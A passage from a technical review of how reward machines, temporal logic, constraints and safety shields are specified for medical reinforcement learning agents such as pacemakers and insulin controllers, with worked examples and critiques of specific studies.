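Komp reports that replacing "always" with "next" improved the fit, and the sequence no longer restarts. The printed formulas also differ in two other places. "Or" has become "and", and a second use of the gel cannula has replaced the irrigation handpiece. The repaired formula therefore no longer requires the surgeon to flush out the remains of the old lens, which the ophthalmologists had described as a separate step.

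The formula can also still be satisfied without performing the operation, because a statement of the form "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. If the surgeon is not using both the forceps and the small knife at the second step, the formula requires nothing further. A reward machine built from it would therefore give full reward to a surgical robot that never touched a tool.

Komp accepts that the result is incomplete and notes that the tool cannot restore a required item missing from the language model's formula. More generally, the solver uses only the traces, so it can move a formula away from the description if that improves the fit. Gupta and colleagues tested the tool on 17 formulas, with descriptions they wrote for the test. In 16 cases the final formula expressed the intended meaning well enough, and the repair improved 12 of them. However, one repair to a rule about a home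 alarm raised the fit from 1.72 to 4.97 but lowered the human grade for meaning from 3.75 to 2.5 out of 5.

All their traces showed correct behaviour, and correct traces cannot reveal that a formula permits too much. Adding a single trace of an operation without forceps, marked as wrong, would have ruled out both cataract formulas.

The description and the traces contributed different things. Without a description, the language model produced little that was useful. When the researchers instead gave the solver an empty template, it found no useful formula within the time limit.

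### From a task description to a reward machine

Language models often failed to write numerical insulin rewards directly, but they now do well at writing short reward machines. *ARM-FM* (2025) presents a system that turns a written task into a reward machine that rewards each subgoal, such as collecting a key before opening a door. In *RM-VLM* (2026), Parac, Ardon and colleagues measured how reliable such a translation is. They tested Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model, on 12 tasks, such as picking up three balls in a certain order without ever picking up a box. The model first chose the labels and then wrote the machine.

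Over ten attempts at each task, 114 of the 120 machines gave the same rewards as an expert-written machine for every possible sequence of labels. The other six were malformed, a fairly safe failure because a program can detect it. When the researchers supplied the labels, all 120 machines were correct. ChatGPT 4.0's mistakes with the cataract formula are therefore a poor guide to what newer models can do, although the cataract description was also much longer and less orderly than these tasks.

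None of the 12 tasks was medical, and none depended on how long anything took. A reward machine can count up to a fixed number, as the 6-tick pacemaker shows, although Parac, Ardon and colleagues say that reward machines cannot express counting. To produce such a machine, the language model would have to write out a state for every tick or give a formula for other software to expand. Each task description also stated everything the agent had to do, whereas a pacemaker description might leave out a rule such as the refractory restart.

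Clinicians could help check a translation without reading any logic. If a language model produces two machines that differ, a program can find a short trace that one accepts and the other rejects, and a clinician can judge whether the trace should be accepted. Shehab and colleagues choose their questions in a similar way. For the pacing rule in which Komp printed "or" instead of "and", such a trace might show a silent heart paced 600 times a minute, which any cardiologist would immediately reject. But if every candidate machine lacks the same rule, comparing them will not reveal the omission.

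## Continuous measurements and unreliable sensors

A pacemaker's reward machine reads events: at each tick, the device either senses a beat or it doesn't. An insulin controller receives a number instead, often every five minutes, and the designer has to turn that number into labels. Suppose a rule requires that glucose is never below 70 mg/dL for more than 15 minutes, and the sensor gives these readings:

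| Minute | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose, mg/dL | 74 | 68 | 66 | 69 | 72 |

Glucose fell below 70 between minutes 0 and 5 and rose back between minutes 15 and 20. If it stayed low in between, the episode lasted between 10 and 20 minutes, so the readings don't show whether the controller broke the rule.

Drawing straight lines between the readings gives an episode of 13.3 minutes, which the rule allows. But if the sensor reads 1 mg/dL too high, the same method gives 15.8 minutes, which violates the rule. Glucose sensors are often wrong by several mg/dL.

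A reward machine could count low readings instead. Two in a row mean a low of less than 15 minutes, and four in a row mean at least 15. Exactly three could mean either. A cautious designer would penalise the third low reading and accept that the agent will sometimes lose points for a low of 11 minutes. With a reading every minute, the uncertainty about an episode's length would shrink from 10 minutes to 2.

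### A score for how well a rule is met

*Signal temporal logic* works with measured quantities directly. Its basic statements are inequalities, such as "glucose is at least 70", which it combines using "and", "or", "not" and versions of "always" and "eventually" with time limits. Duration Calculus only makes a formula true or false, but signal temporal logic also gives it a score, called its *robustness*. A positive score means that the signal meets the formula, and a negative one means that it doesn't. Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, use the standard rules, which build the score up from the parts of the formula:

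| Formula | Robustness |
|---|---|
| $x\ge 70$ | $x-70$ |
| not A | Minus the score of A |
| A and B | The smaller of the two scores |
| A or B | The larger of the two scores |
| Always A | The smallest score of A in the period |
| Eventually A | The largest score of A in the period |

For the five readings, the scores of "at least 70" are 4, −2, −4, −1 and 2. The score of "always at least 70" is the smallest of these, −4.

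The 15-minute rule needs both kinds of time operator. From any moment on, glucose must be at least 70 at some point in the next 15 minutes:

$$G\,F_{[0,15]}(x\ge 70)$$

$G$ means "always", as before, and $F$ means "eventually". From minute 5, the readings in the next 15 minutes are 68, 66, 69 and 72. The highest, 72, gives a score of +2. From minute 0, the score is +4. If glucose stays above 72 afterwards, the formula's score is +2, so the readings meet the rule.

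Joining the readings with straight lines lowers the score from +2 to +0.67. The worst 15 minutes now begin between two readings, at minute 2.8, and glucose peaks at 70.67 mg/dL in that time. Robustness measures how far every value could fall before the verdict changes, so an error of 1 mg/dL, which is larger than 0.67, was enough to reverse it. The score of +2 overstated the margin because it left out glucose levels between readings.

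### Where the score misleads

Readings of 69 and 40 both break the rule "always at least 70", but their scores are −1 and −30. These scores help early in training, when an agent may break the rule in every run and would learn nothing if each one were just marked as a failure.

However, the score of an "always" rule depends only on the worst reading. One reading of 66 scores −4, and so does a whole night at 66. Once glucose has reached 66, nothing the agent does later can raise the score.

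The score also treats equal distances outside the range as equally bad. Under the rule "between 70 and 180", readings of 60 and 190 both score −10, although 60 is more dangerous. The best possible score is 55, at a glucose of 125, so an agent that maximises robustness would try to move a patient from a healthy 90 towards 125. If a formula limits both glucose and the insulin dose, the score is the smaller of a margin in mg/dL and a margin in units of insulin, so the designer has to decide how many mg/dL should count the same as one unit of insulin.

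Averaging robustness over runs can also favour a policy that breaks the rule more often. Suppose that under one policy the lowest glucose reading is 75 in every run, so it always scores +5. Under another, the lowest reading is 110 in 40% of runs and 60 in the rest, so it averages +10 despite breaking the rule in 60% of runs. For this reason, *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) trains agents to maximise the probability of meeting the formula, and uses average robustness only as an extra measure in tests.

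Robustness also depends on history, so it can't serve as an ordinary reward unless the agent has access to that history. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues limit the problem by using formulas about short periods as the labels of a reward machine. During a run, their software calculates the range of possible final robustness values. For the rule "always at least 70", a reading of 66 means the final value can't be above −4, so the rule is already broken. After a single reading of 74, the final value could still be anything up to +4. The machine changes state when the top or bottom of this range crosses a threshold. The designer of an insulin controller could make "low for 15 minutes" one label and use a small reward machine to determine what follows from it. The agent also receives the recent robustness values, because the machine's state alone doesn't show how close a label is to becoming true. The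 researchers demonstrate the method on a grid puzzle, a pole balanced on a cart and highway driving.

### A new timer for every low reading

Bozkurt and colleagues translate the whole formula into a reward machine using a timed automaton that can split into copies. Each copy has its own clock, and every copy has to succeed. For the 15-minute rule, each low reading would start a new copy with its clock at zero. The readings at minutes 5, 10 and 15 start three copies. When the reading of 72 arrives at minute 20, their clocks show 15, 10 and 5 minutes, so all three succeed. If that reading had arrived at minute 21, the first copy would have failed. When the formula contains an "or", the agent picks which branch to follow as an extra action.

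The copies share a total weight of 1. At each split, half of the main copy's weight goes to the new timer. The agent earns a small reward $r$ at each step, multiplied by the weight in accepting states. With a discount factor of $1-r$, full reward at every step adds up to 1:

$$r+(1-r)\,r+(1-r)^2r+\dots=1$$

A running timer is not in an accepting state, so its share of the weight earns no reward. If glucose recovers in time, that share earns reward again. Otherwise, the agent loses it permanently.

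The machine can also allow for measurement error. Suppose the designer assumes that sensor errors are uniformly distributed between -10 and +10 mg/dL. If the sensor reads 72, the true value then has a 60% chance of being 70 or more. The machine treats 0.4 of its weight as low and puts half of that, 0.2, on a new timer. With $r=0.1$, the step earns 0.08 instead of 0.1, so the agent has an incentive to keep the value well above 70.

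Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a policy with an expected return of exactly 1 meets the formula with probability 1. But the policy earns no reward while a timer is running, so even a permitted 10-minute low brings the return below 1. For this rule, the guarantee covers only policies that never produce a low reading.

Returns just below 1 can also hide serious violations. The weight that moves to a timer doesn't go back to the main copy after glucose recovers. After ten clearly low readings, all followed by recovery in time, the main copy has 1/1,024 of the weight left. If glucose then stays low all night, the agent loses less than 0.1% of its future reward. A designer would need to restore the main copy's weight after each recovery to use this machine for long-term treatment.

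The researchers tested the method on a simulated cart and four simulated robot arms and hands. In each task, the agent had to move a measured position above 3 and then below −3, while staying between −6 and 6. A harder version also required it to return to the centre within 30 steps of visiting either target. The comparison agents used robustness as their reward. Some received the last 5, 50 or 500 positions, and others had a recurrent network that could learn what to remember.

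Without the time limit, the reward machine agents soon satisfied the formula in every test run and did better than the comparison agents in every task but one. With the time limit, the comparison agents did much worse, while the reward machine agents still reached perfect or nearly perfect success rates. A version without the allowance for measurement error succeeded about as often, but usually with smaller margins. The comparison agents had both a different reward and a different kind of memory, so the experiment doesn't show which difference caused their worse results.

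The best possible robustness in these tasks was 1.5, at a position of 4.5, halfway between the target's edge and the safety limit. This follows from the usual rule that two conditions joined by "and" get the smaller of their two scores. The paper has "max" in that rule, presumably by mistake, since a glucose of 66 would then score +114 on "between 70 and 180".

### Monitors that store the worst value so far

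*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) uses labels with values from 0 to 1. In its cart example, "balanced" is 1 when the pole is upright and falls steadily to 0 at an angle of 0.209 radians. The designer of an insulin controller might similarly have "safe" rise steadily from 0 at 70 mg/dL to 1 at 100 mg/dL, so a reading of 74 mg/dL would have a value of about 0.13.

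A program builds the monitor from the formula piece by piece. The monitor stores the lowest value so far for each "always" and the highest for each "eventually", and updates them at every step. Adalat and Belardinelli prove that the monitor's reward equals the formula's value on the trace, and that the monitor grows only in proportion to the formula's size. These formulas have no time limits, so the 15-minute rule would need a label that already included the timing.

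Once the agent breaks a safety rule, a veto gives it a fixed reward of zero or less at every later step, so it can't make up for the violation by collecting other rewards. But like the absorbing state in the 6-tick pacemaker machine, the veto also leaves no reward for recovery. If a single reading of 68 triggers it, the agent gets no extra reward for treating the low.

The stored values can also bring back the problem that reward machines are meant to solve, where rewards depend on history that is missing from the agent's state. Adalat and Belardinelli define the agent's combined state as the environment's state and the monitor's state, without the stored values. Suppose "safe" is now 0.95 in two runs, but its lowest value so far was 0.9 in one and 0.4 in the other. The "always" rule then gives different rewards in the same combined state. A designer can fix this by including the stored values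 in the state.

Adalat and Belardinelli compared graded monitors with yes-or-no monitors and with each task's original hand-written reward in 12 simulated environments. The table shows six of them. The scores are average percentages of task completion over all of training, so they reflect learning speed as well as final performance.

| Environment | Yes-or-no monitor | Graded monitor | Hand-written reward |
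|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a two-part arm | 4.8 | 94.8 | 99.1 |
| Swinging up a pendulum | 45.0 | 72.1 | 74.4 |
| Driving a weak car up a hill | 37.0 | 42.3 | 39.8 |
| Frozen lake | 62.2 | 59.0 | 58.9 |
| Pushing boxes | 52.0 | 53.2 | 50.2 |
| Conveyor belt | 27.1 | 28.7 | 61.0 |

The graded monitor beat the yes-or-no monitor in 11 of the 12 environments, often by only a point or two. The exception was the frozen lake, although the paper says that graded monitors consistently match or beat the others. Adalat and Belardinelli point out that distance to the goal is a poor measure of progress in grid worlds because it ignores obstacles. The hand-written reward did best in nine environments. In the cart task, the completion score is an average of the two graded labels, which favours the monitor that trains on them.

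### Counters

Some machines can store numbers without a separate state for each one. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) builds reward machines from a language that can count events and store values. In one example, an agent that moves north by any distance must next move south by the same distance. A medical version could store a patient's last vasopressor dose and check the next one against it. It could also compare a pacemaker's lifetime totals of pulses and sensed beats, which a finite reward machine can't do. The agent receives the stored values as part of its state. But the machine may have infinitely many states, so nobody can check it row by row as they could the 6-tick table.

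### How long a wrong label matters

An error in a label can affect rewards long after the step where it occurs. Suppose the heart is silent and the 6-tick pacemaker picks up a burst of noise at tick 4. The machine counts the noise as a beat and returns to state 1. At tick 6, when the patient needs a pulse, the machine is in state 2. The controller loses a point and sends the machine into the violation state if it paces at tick 6. It earns +1 if it waits until tick 10, but by then the patient has gone 1.67 seconds without a heartbeat.

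After the pulse at tick 10, the machine's state matches the heart again. Every real beat that the device senses outside the refractory period also resets the machine, so one false signal does limited harm if the controller follows the machine. The violation state has no such reset. A machine that records whether an insulin patient has had a severe low that day has a similar problem, since one false reading would affect its rewards until midnight. Designers can reduce the harm from bad labels by making machines return often to a state that fresh measurements can confirm.

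Wrong labels also affect treatment after training, because the device has to work out the reward machine's state from its own sensors even if a simulator supplied perfect labels in training.

### Probabilities for the machine's state

A controller can keep a *belief*, which is a probability for each state the machine might be in, instead of settling on one state. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways to estimate the state. The simplest takes the most likely label at each step and treats it as certain. Another updates the belief at each step using the probability of every label, as if errors at different steps were independent. The last trains a neural network to predict the machine's state from the whole history.

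Independence is a risky assumption. In one of their examples, a mining robot digs at a spot that has a 30% chance of containing gold. If it digs there $k$ times and treats each attempt as new evidence, its estimated chance of having found gold becomes

$$1-0.7^k$$

The calculated chance rises to 51% after two attempts and 97% after ten. But it should stay at 30%, because the spot either contains gold or it doesn't.

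Glucose sensors have the same problem, because a badly calibrated sensor may read too high for hours. With the earlier assumption of errors up to 10 mg/dL, the readings of 68, 66 and 69 have chances of 60%, 70% and 55% of being truly low. The chance that all three are low is 23% if the errors are independent, and 55% if the sensor is off by the same amount each time. The independent update therefore understates the chance of three lows in a row, although it exaggerated the chance of finding gold at least once.

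Li and colleagues tested the methods in four simulated environments. With single labels, an agent learned to reverse through a red traffic light because its forward-facing camera couldn't detect the light. With independent updates, a cleaning robot often stayed in the hall while its estimated probability that the kitchen was clean kept rising. The network that used the whole history performed almost as well as an agent with perfect labels. In the three larger environments, the researchers trained this network on 2,000 runs with the reward machine's true state labelled at every step. An insulin version would need accurate blood glucose measurements alongside the sensor readings, including enough dangerously low values for the network to learn from.

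Parac and colleagues deal with noisy labels while also learning the machine itself. Their method, Prob-IRM, first uses Bayes' rule to work out how far to trust each label. In a medical version of their example, 2 of every 108 readings are truly low, and a "low" label is correct 99% of the time for both low and normal glucose. The probability that a reading labelled "low" really is low is then only

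$$\frac{0.99\times\frac{2}{108}}{0.99\times\frac{2}{108}+0.01\times\frac{106}{108}}\approx 0.65$$

Most readings are normal, so even a 1% error rate produces many false lows.

The program uses each noisy trace to generate ten versions of what might have happened. It then searches for a machine that explains most of them without being too complicated. If the belief at the end of a run too often disagrees with whether the run succeeded, the program learns a new machine. This check requires knowing for certain how each run ended, which isn't possible with a pacemaker because its task never ends.

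The researchers tested the method on errands in an office grid and on touching coloured balls in order. In the main tests, labels for the first required event were correct 100%, 90% or 80% of the time, and all other labels were always correct. Prob-IRM nearly always matched an agent that had a correct, hand-written reward machine, though it took longer to train. The exception was the hardest office task at 80%, where it did worse. An older method that treats every label as correct solved the office tasks when labels were perfect but did much worse when they were noisy.

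When the researchers made all the relevant labels unreliable in the coffee task, the learned machine did better than the hand-written one. At each step, the hand-written machine assigned a small probability to the task being finished, and these probabilities added up until runs stopped too early. Longer tasks were harder to learn. With labels correct 80% of the time, agents did well when they had to visit up to three places in order, worse with four, and very badly with five.

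Prob-IRM also treats repeated labels as independent. If the robot stands still while its sensor keeps reporting coffee, the calculated probability that it has coffee rises from 65% to 88% and then 96%. Parac and colleagues acknowledge this but report that it had little effect in their tests.

### The time step in clinical records

Hospital records create another timing problem because staff measure glucose and change doses at irregular intervals. Before training an agent, researchers usually divide each record into equal time steps and average the measurements within each step. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) found that 43 of 50 medical studies used data processed into regular time steps. Only three of the 50 had tested their agent prospectively on people.

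Averaging can hide dangerous episodes. Readings of 55, 110, 120 and 135 over four hours average 105, so a rule about 15 minutes below 70 cannot detect the low from the average.

Grouping measurements into fixed time steps can also reverse the apparent order of cause and effect. Suppose glucose reaches 250 mg/dL at 10:10 and a nurse raises the insulin at 10:24. To avoid using measurements taken after a decision, researchers may pair each hour's dose with the previous hour's average glucose. The processed record then pairs the higher dose with glucose from before 10:00, and the spike seems to follow the dose. Frost and colleagues examined the records of 12,238 intensive care patients on insulin infusions. Processing reversed the order in more than 70% of the cases where staff had adjusted insulin after a high or low reading, and wider time steps made this more common.

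To measure the effect on treatment, the researchers ran a trial on virtual patients in a modified UVA/Padova simulator. The time between dosing decisions varied at random from 10 minutes to two hours. A moderately good agent treated 18 virtual patients to produce the training records. The researchers then used three offline learning algorithms to train new agents on the original records and on versions with steps of 10 minutes, two hours and four hours. They tested the new agents on six other virtual patients.

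| Training records | Result when treating virtual patients |
|---|---|
| Original irregular timing | The best returns for the two algorithms that try to improve on the recorded treatment |
| 10-minute steps | A modest improvement on the recorded treatment with one algorithm, none with the others |
| 2-hour steps | No improvement, and worse than with 10-minute steps |
| 4-hour steps | Worse than the recorded treatment with every algorithm |

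Agents trained on processed records scored up to 60% lower than those trained on the originals. Only training on the original records consistently both increased the time in the target range and reduced the share of runs that ended early because of extreme glucose.

The 10-minute records kept all the measurements but split one long decision into many short ones. An agent trained on them learns to expect another chance to adjust the dose in 10 minutes, when the dose may run for two hours. The original records avoid this problem if the algorithm discounts future reward by the actual time between decisions, as Frost and colleagues' algorithm did.

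The usual safety check, estimating each agent's performance from the records alone, did not reveal the damage. For the two-hour and four-hour versions, the estimated returns were 1.5 to 3 times better than those the agents achieved. These estimates contained the same distortions as the training data. With the original timing, the estimates were reasonably accurate.

The agents in this trial used an ordinary reward based on glucose risk, not a reward machine. A reward machine trained on the same four-hour averages would receive labels with the same errors, and changing its states or rewards could not recover the missing lows. The size of the effect in real hospitals is uncertain because the simulation used random decision times, while clinicians tend to act sooner when a patient is getting worse.

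## Shields and constraints when reward is not enough

Even if a reward machine describes the right treatment and its labels are accurate, an agent that trains on it can still do harm, because the penalty comes only after a mistake. Mistakes on a simulated heart harm no patient. But Komp wants pacemakers to keep learning after surgeons implant them, when a mistake could be a mistimed pulse in a real heart.

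A trained agent may also meet a situation it never saw in training. A Q-learning table still holds its initial values for that situation, and a neural network extrapolates from others that may not be very similar. In the review *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out that penalties cannot guarantee safety even when the agent stops exploring and always takes the action it rates highest. Designers can also limit harm separately from reward, or block unsafe actions before they reach the patient.

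### A separate limit on harm

In a *constrained* problem, each step produces a reward $R$ and a cost $C$, which measures harm. The agent maximises the return while keeping the expected total cost within a limit $d$:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^tR(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^tC(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d$$

If $C$ is 1 for each hour with glucose below 70 mg/dL, $d$ is roughly the average number of low hours per day that the designer will accept. A limit of one low hour a day would exclude the earlier treatment rule that doubled the low hours but reduced the high ones.

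Many algorithms solve the problem by training on $R-\lambda C$. They raise the weight $\lambda$ while the average cost is above $d$ and lower it when the cost is below. The agent still learns from a penalty, but the designer chooses a limit in hours and the algorithm adjusts the size of the penalty to meet it.

The limit applies to an average, so it doesn't protect every run. A policy that causes an hour of low glucose every day has the same average as one that causes none for nine days and ten hours on the tenth, but ten hours in one day could kill the patient. The insulin constraint of Thomas and colleagues also limited an average.

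A designer can get closer to protecting single runs by assigning a cost of 1 to any run that contains an unsafe moment and 0 to any other run. The average cost is then the probability of an unsafe run.

### Safety between two checks

Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment*, set a limit of this kind for sepsis:

$$\Pr\big(x_t\text{ is safe at every time }t\text{ from }0\text{ to }T\big)\ge 1-\alpha$$

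Here $x_t$ is the patient's condition. With α = 0.05, at most one run in 20 may contain an unsafe moment, even between measurements. The agent chooses both the treatment and the time of the next measurement, and the number of measurements is limited.

The method requires a safety margin at each check. In the experiments, blood lactate had to stay at or below 8.5 mmol/L. If lactate might rise by 1.5 mmol/L before the next check, it must be no higher than 7 mmol/L now. If the next check comes sooner, lactate has less time to rise, so the margin can be smaller.

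At each check, the patient might not meet the margin, or the patient's condition might then change by more than the margin allows. The researchers therefore divide α by twice the number of checks. With α = 0.05 and eight checks, each of these two failures is allowed a probability of at most 0.3% at each check.

The agents trained on a simulator, and each policy ran 500 times with eight checks. The table shows the percentage of runs in which lactate stayed within the limit from hour 20 on.

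| Training algorithm | Agent chooses when to check | Equally spaced checks |
|---|---|---|
| CPO, with a safety constraint | 100.0 | 0.6 |
| PCPO, with a safety constraint | 99.6 | 4.6 |
| SAC, without one | 25.8 | 0.0 |
| TRPO, without one | 3.2 | 0.2 |

Safety required both the constraint and control over the timing of the checks, and it did not make treatment worse. The CPO agent that chose its own timing also had the lowest average organ failure score, 7.85, compared with 8.15 for CPO with equally spaced checks.

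"Safe" means little here, though, because average lactate was 6.2 under the CPO agent with a 100% safety rate. The researchers acknowledge that lactate above 2 is abnormal and that patients above 4 are much more likely to die. They also built the main simulator from one patient's records, and replaced the calculated margin with a constant because the calculated one could make training unstable. The proof covers only the finished policy, not the treatments the agent tries while learning.

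*MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026), from largely the same group, turned this approach into a benchmark with separate simulated models for individual patients. It covers acute hypotension (dangerously low blood pressure) as well as sepsis, and reports safety separately from treatment effectiveness.

### Computing a shield

A *shield* checks each action before it takes effect. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) showed how to compute one for a learning agent from two finite-state machines. The first, a *safety automaton*, tracks whether the trace has broken a rule, like the pacemaker reward machine without the rewards. The second, a simplified model of the environment, lists every possible outcome of each action without giving probabilities.

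The computation treats the environment as an opponent that always makes the worst possible move:

1. Pair every state of the safety automaton with every state of the model.
2. Mark the pairs in which a rule is already broken.
3. Mark any pair from which the environment could force a move to a marked pair, whatever the agent does. Repeat this until there are no more pairs to mark.
4. In each unmarked pair, allow only the actions that are certain to lead to another unmarked pair.

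The third step makes the shield account for the later effects of an action. In one example, a controller opens and closes the inlet valve of a 100-litre water tank, which must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open, and the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds. Opening it at 94 litres breaks no rule immediately, but 6 more litres could arrive before the controller may close it. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres.

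A shield for insulin dosing must also look ahead, because a controller can't take back a dose. Suppose the designer assumes each unit lowers glucose by at most 50 mg/dL. A patient's glucose is 150, with no insulin still acting. One unit could lower it to 100 and two could lower it to 50, so a shield against readings below 70 allows only one. If a unit from an earlier dose hasn't taken effect yet, the shield allows none.

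The guarantee depends on the assumed drop of 50 per unit. In a patient whose glucose falls by 90 per unit, the permitted unit leads to a reading of 60. If the designer assumes 90 for everyone, the shield forbids even one unit at 150, and patients who respond less strongly are left with higher glucose. An absolute guarantee requires a model that covers every response a patient might have, not just the average one.

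Alshiekh and colleagues' shield stops restricting the agent if the environment does something the model excludes, because the guarantee no longer holds. That would be a poor default when a patient responds unusually. Könighofer and colleagues recommend a fallback, such as a fixed action or the least dangerous one available. For example, a pacemaker could return to its standard settings.

Designers can avoid planning for every conceivable response by allowing a small risk. The model then includes the probabilities of different responses, and the shield permits an action if the agent could still keep the chance of harm within some number of steps below a threshold. But the shield doesn't count risks that the agent has already taken. An agent that takes a permitted 1% risk every hour has a 21% chance of causing harm within a day.

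A shield can give the agent a list of allowed actions, or let it choose freely and replace any forbidden choice. With replacement, the designer may penalise the agent for the forbidden choice or give it the reward that the replacement earned. Training doesn't guarantee in either case that the agent will stop choosing forbidden actions, so Alshiekh and colleagues say the shield must stay on afterwards. In their simulated driving test, an agent with no shield was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded agent learned faster and never crashed.

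A shield with strict enough rules makes learning unnecessary. For the 6-tick pacemaker, such a shield would permit only one action in each state, so it would already be a working pacemaker.

### A heart that drops every third beat

Komp likewise sees little use in training an agent to copy a controller that software can generate directly from the specification, so he gives the agent a decision that the standard pacemaker handles poorly. In *Mobitz II* heart block, some atrial beats fail to reach the ventricles. In his case study, every third atrial beat is blocked, which can leave a patient tired and prone to fainting.

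A standard dual-chamber pacemaker supplies a missing ventricular beat only after waiting as long as its settings allow for the heart to beat on its own. In one example, the natural ventricular beat comes 7 ticks after the atrial beat, and the paced one comes after 15. When the patient's heart is beating fast, the late beat can feel out of step.

In Komp's design, the standard pacemaker stays in control and will still pace at tick 15. The agent can only pace earlier, within a permitted window that opens when the next natural beat is due, judging by the last one. Pacing one tick after the window opens gives the heart a chance to beat first and earns the highest reward, 5. The reward then falls by 1 for each tick of delay until it reaches 0. The shield allows a pace only while the device is waiting for a ventricular beat, and only if the pace stays within the upper and lower rate limits.

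Dole and colleagues published an earlier version of this experiment, in which the best moment to pace was two ticks after the natural beat was due. In one stretch of the simulation, the atria beat at ticks 834 and 859, and the ventricles followed seven ticks later each time, at 841 and 866. The atria beat again at 884, but no ventricular beat followed at 891. The agent paced at 893, while the standard device would have waited until 899.

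The simulated heart sped up and slowed down at random in both versions. In Komp's test of the standard pacemaker, natural beats came 5, 7 or 9 ticks after the atrial beat and every paced beat came at 15 ticks, so the paced beats were 6 to 10 ticks late. With the agent, paced beats came within 3 ticks of the natural timing. For example, when natural beats came at tick 6, paced beats came at tick 9.

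On Komp's scale, a pace at tick 9 is two ticks later than ideal and earns 3 instead of 5. Dole and colleagues report the same timing and explain that their agent's target was tick 8. Pacing then would have exceeded the upper rate limit, so the safety rule correctly overrode that target.

The result doesn't show that the task needs a learning agent. The window opens at the last natural interval, so a program that waits one tick longer than that interval should do about as well, but Komp does not compare the agent with such a program. He argues that ordinary code would have to average recent beats and would lag behind changes in heart rate, though his agent also takes a beat to recognise a new rate.

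### The risk in loosening a rule

The standard specification fixes the time of the ventricular pace, so a shield built from it would have blocked every early pace. Komp therefore wrote a *permissive specification*, which relaxes only this requirement. It lets the agent pace at any time between the end of the ventricular refractory period and the end of the wait for a ventricular beat.

Other rules depended on the fixed time, so the agent's pace now has to end the wait for a ventricular beat and start the countdown to the next atrial beat. If the designer forgot the first change, the device might pace the ventricle at tick 8 on the agent's instruction and again at tick 15 on its own. Komp warns that the designer has to understand all the combinations a relaxed rule permits and make sure none increases the risk to the patient.

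Some of those combinations depend on how the heart changes. Suppose natural beats have been coming after 7 ticks, then the heart slows and the next would come after 9. The agent paces at 8. The patient didn't need that pulse, and because the device never senses the natural beat, its record of the last natural interval stays at 7. It could go on pacing just ahead of a heart that can beat on its own. Every pulse might respect the rate limits, and a reward based on the old interval would give the full 5 points each time. Under the strict rule, the device would have waited until tick 15 before pacing, so it would have sensed the natural beat at tick 9.

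### Safe on one patient, unsafe on the next

Insulin agents must handle differences between patients as well as changes within one patient. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* tested whether constrained agents remain safe on new patients. The researchers trained eight constrained algorithms on simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, type 2 diabetes treated with a pump, and type 2 diabetes without a pump. Each policy learned from a single child, adolescent or adult and was then tested for seven simulated days on patients it had never treated.

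The targets were glucose in range for more than 80% of the time and an average risk index below 5. Seven of the eight algorithms met both targets on the training patients, with 83% to 89% of time in range. On new patients, the same seven missed both, with 74% to 78% of time in range and a risk index of 5.7 to 6.6. The eighth algorithm, PCPO, kept glucose in range less than 40% of the time in both groups.

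A constraint limits expected harm only in the environment where the agent trains. If a new patient is more sensitive to insulin, the same doses can cause more episodes of low blood glucose than the limit allows. Training on one patient is a severe test, and a more varied group might have produced more robust policies.

The researchers then added a *predictive shield*, without retraining the policies. Because these agents recommend both insulin doses and meals, a neural network forecasts the patient's glucose under each combination of likely dose and possible meal. It adapts to a new patient by combining several learned glucose curves to fit that patient's recent readings. In tests, its two-hour forecasts were off by an average of 2.8 mg/dL.

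| Glucose now, mg/dL | What the shield does |
|---|---|
| Below 60 | Blocks insulin and calls for carbohydrate, such as 15 g |
| From 60 up to 80 | Leaves the policy alone |
| 80 or more | Makes actions less likely if the forecast goes below 80 or too high |

The threshold of 80 leaves a margin of 10 above the usual limit for hypoglycaemia. The researchers prove that if the forecast is no more than 10 too high with probability $1-\alpha$, then an action the shield permits keeps glucose at or above 70 with at least that probability. But the proof doesn't cover everything the shielded policy might do, and the shield makes a dangerous action less likely without ruling it out. The shield also does not intervene between 60 and 80, where small forecast errors had made it recommend carbohydrate repeatedly.

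The next table shows how the shield changed results for new patients, averaged over the eight algorithms. Variability is the standard deviation of glucose as a percentage of its mean.

| Patients | Time in range, percentage points | Range across algorithms | Risk index | Variability, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | +4.5 | −0.2 to +8.1 | −1.2 | −2.5 |
| Type 2 with a pump | +7.8 | +2.0 to +14.2 | −1.6 | −1.7 |
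| Type 2 without a pump | +4.4 | +0.7 to +11.8 | −1.1 | −0.1 |

The shield helped most patients. For example, time in range rose from about 82% to 95% under one policy for type 2 diabetes. But for patients without a pump, three of the algorithms increased time in range by 0.7 to 4.5 points while glucose variability rose by 4 to 5 points.

A simpler shield with fixed glucose and insulin thresholds often made treatment worse than no shield. It responded to high glucose with a large insulin correction, which made glucose too low. It then called for food, which raised glucose again. Each rule was reasonable for the current reading, but together they made glucose swing.

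All these patients were simulated. The researchers warn that an unannounced meal or acute stress could make the forecasts wrong, and that is also when a patient is most likely to need protection.

### Correcting the dose after the agent chooses it

Zhao and colleagues, whose artificial pancreas uses a reward between 0 and 1, added a module that adjusts each dose before the pump delivers it. The module multiplies the dose by

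$$\frac{g_t}{112.5}\times\left(\frac{g_t}{g_{t-1}}\right)^2$$

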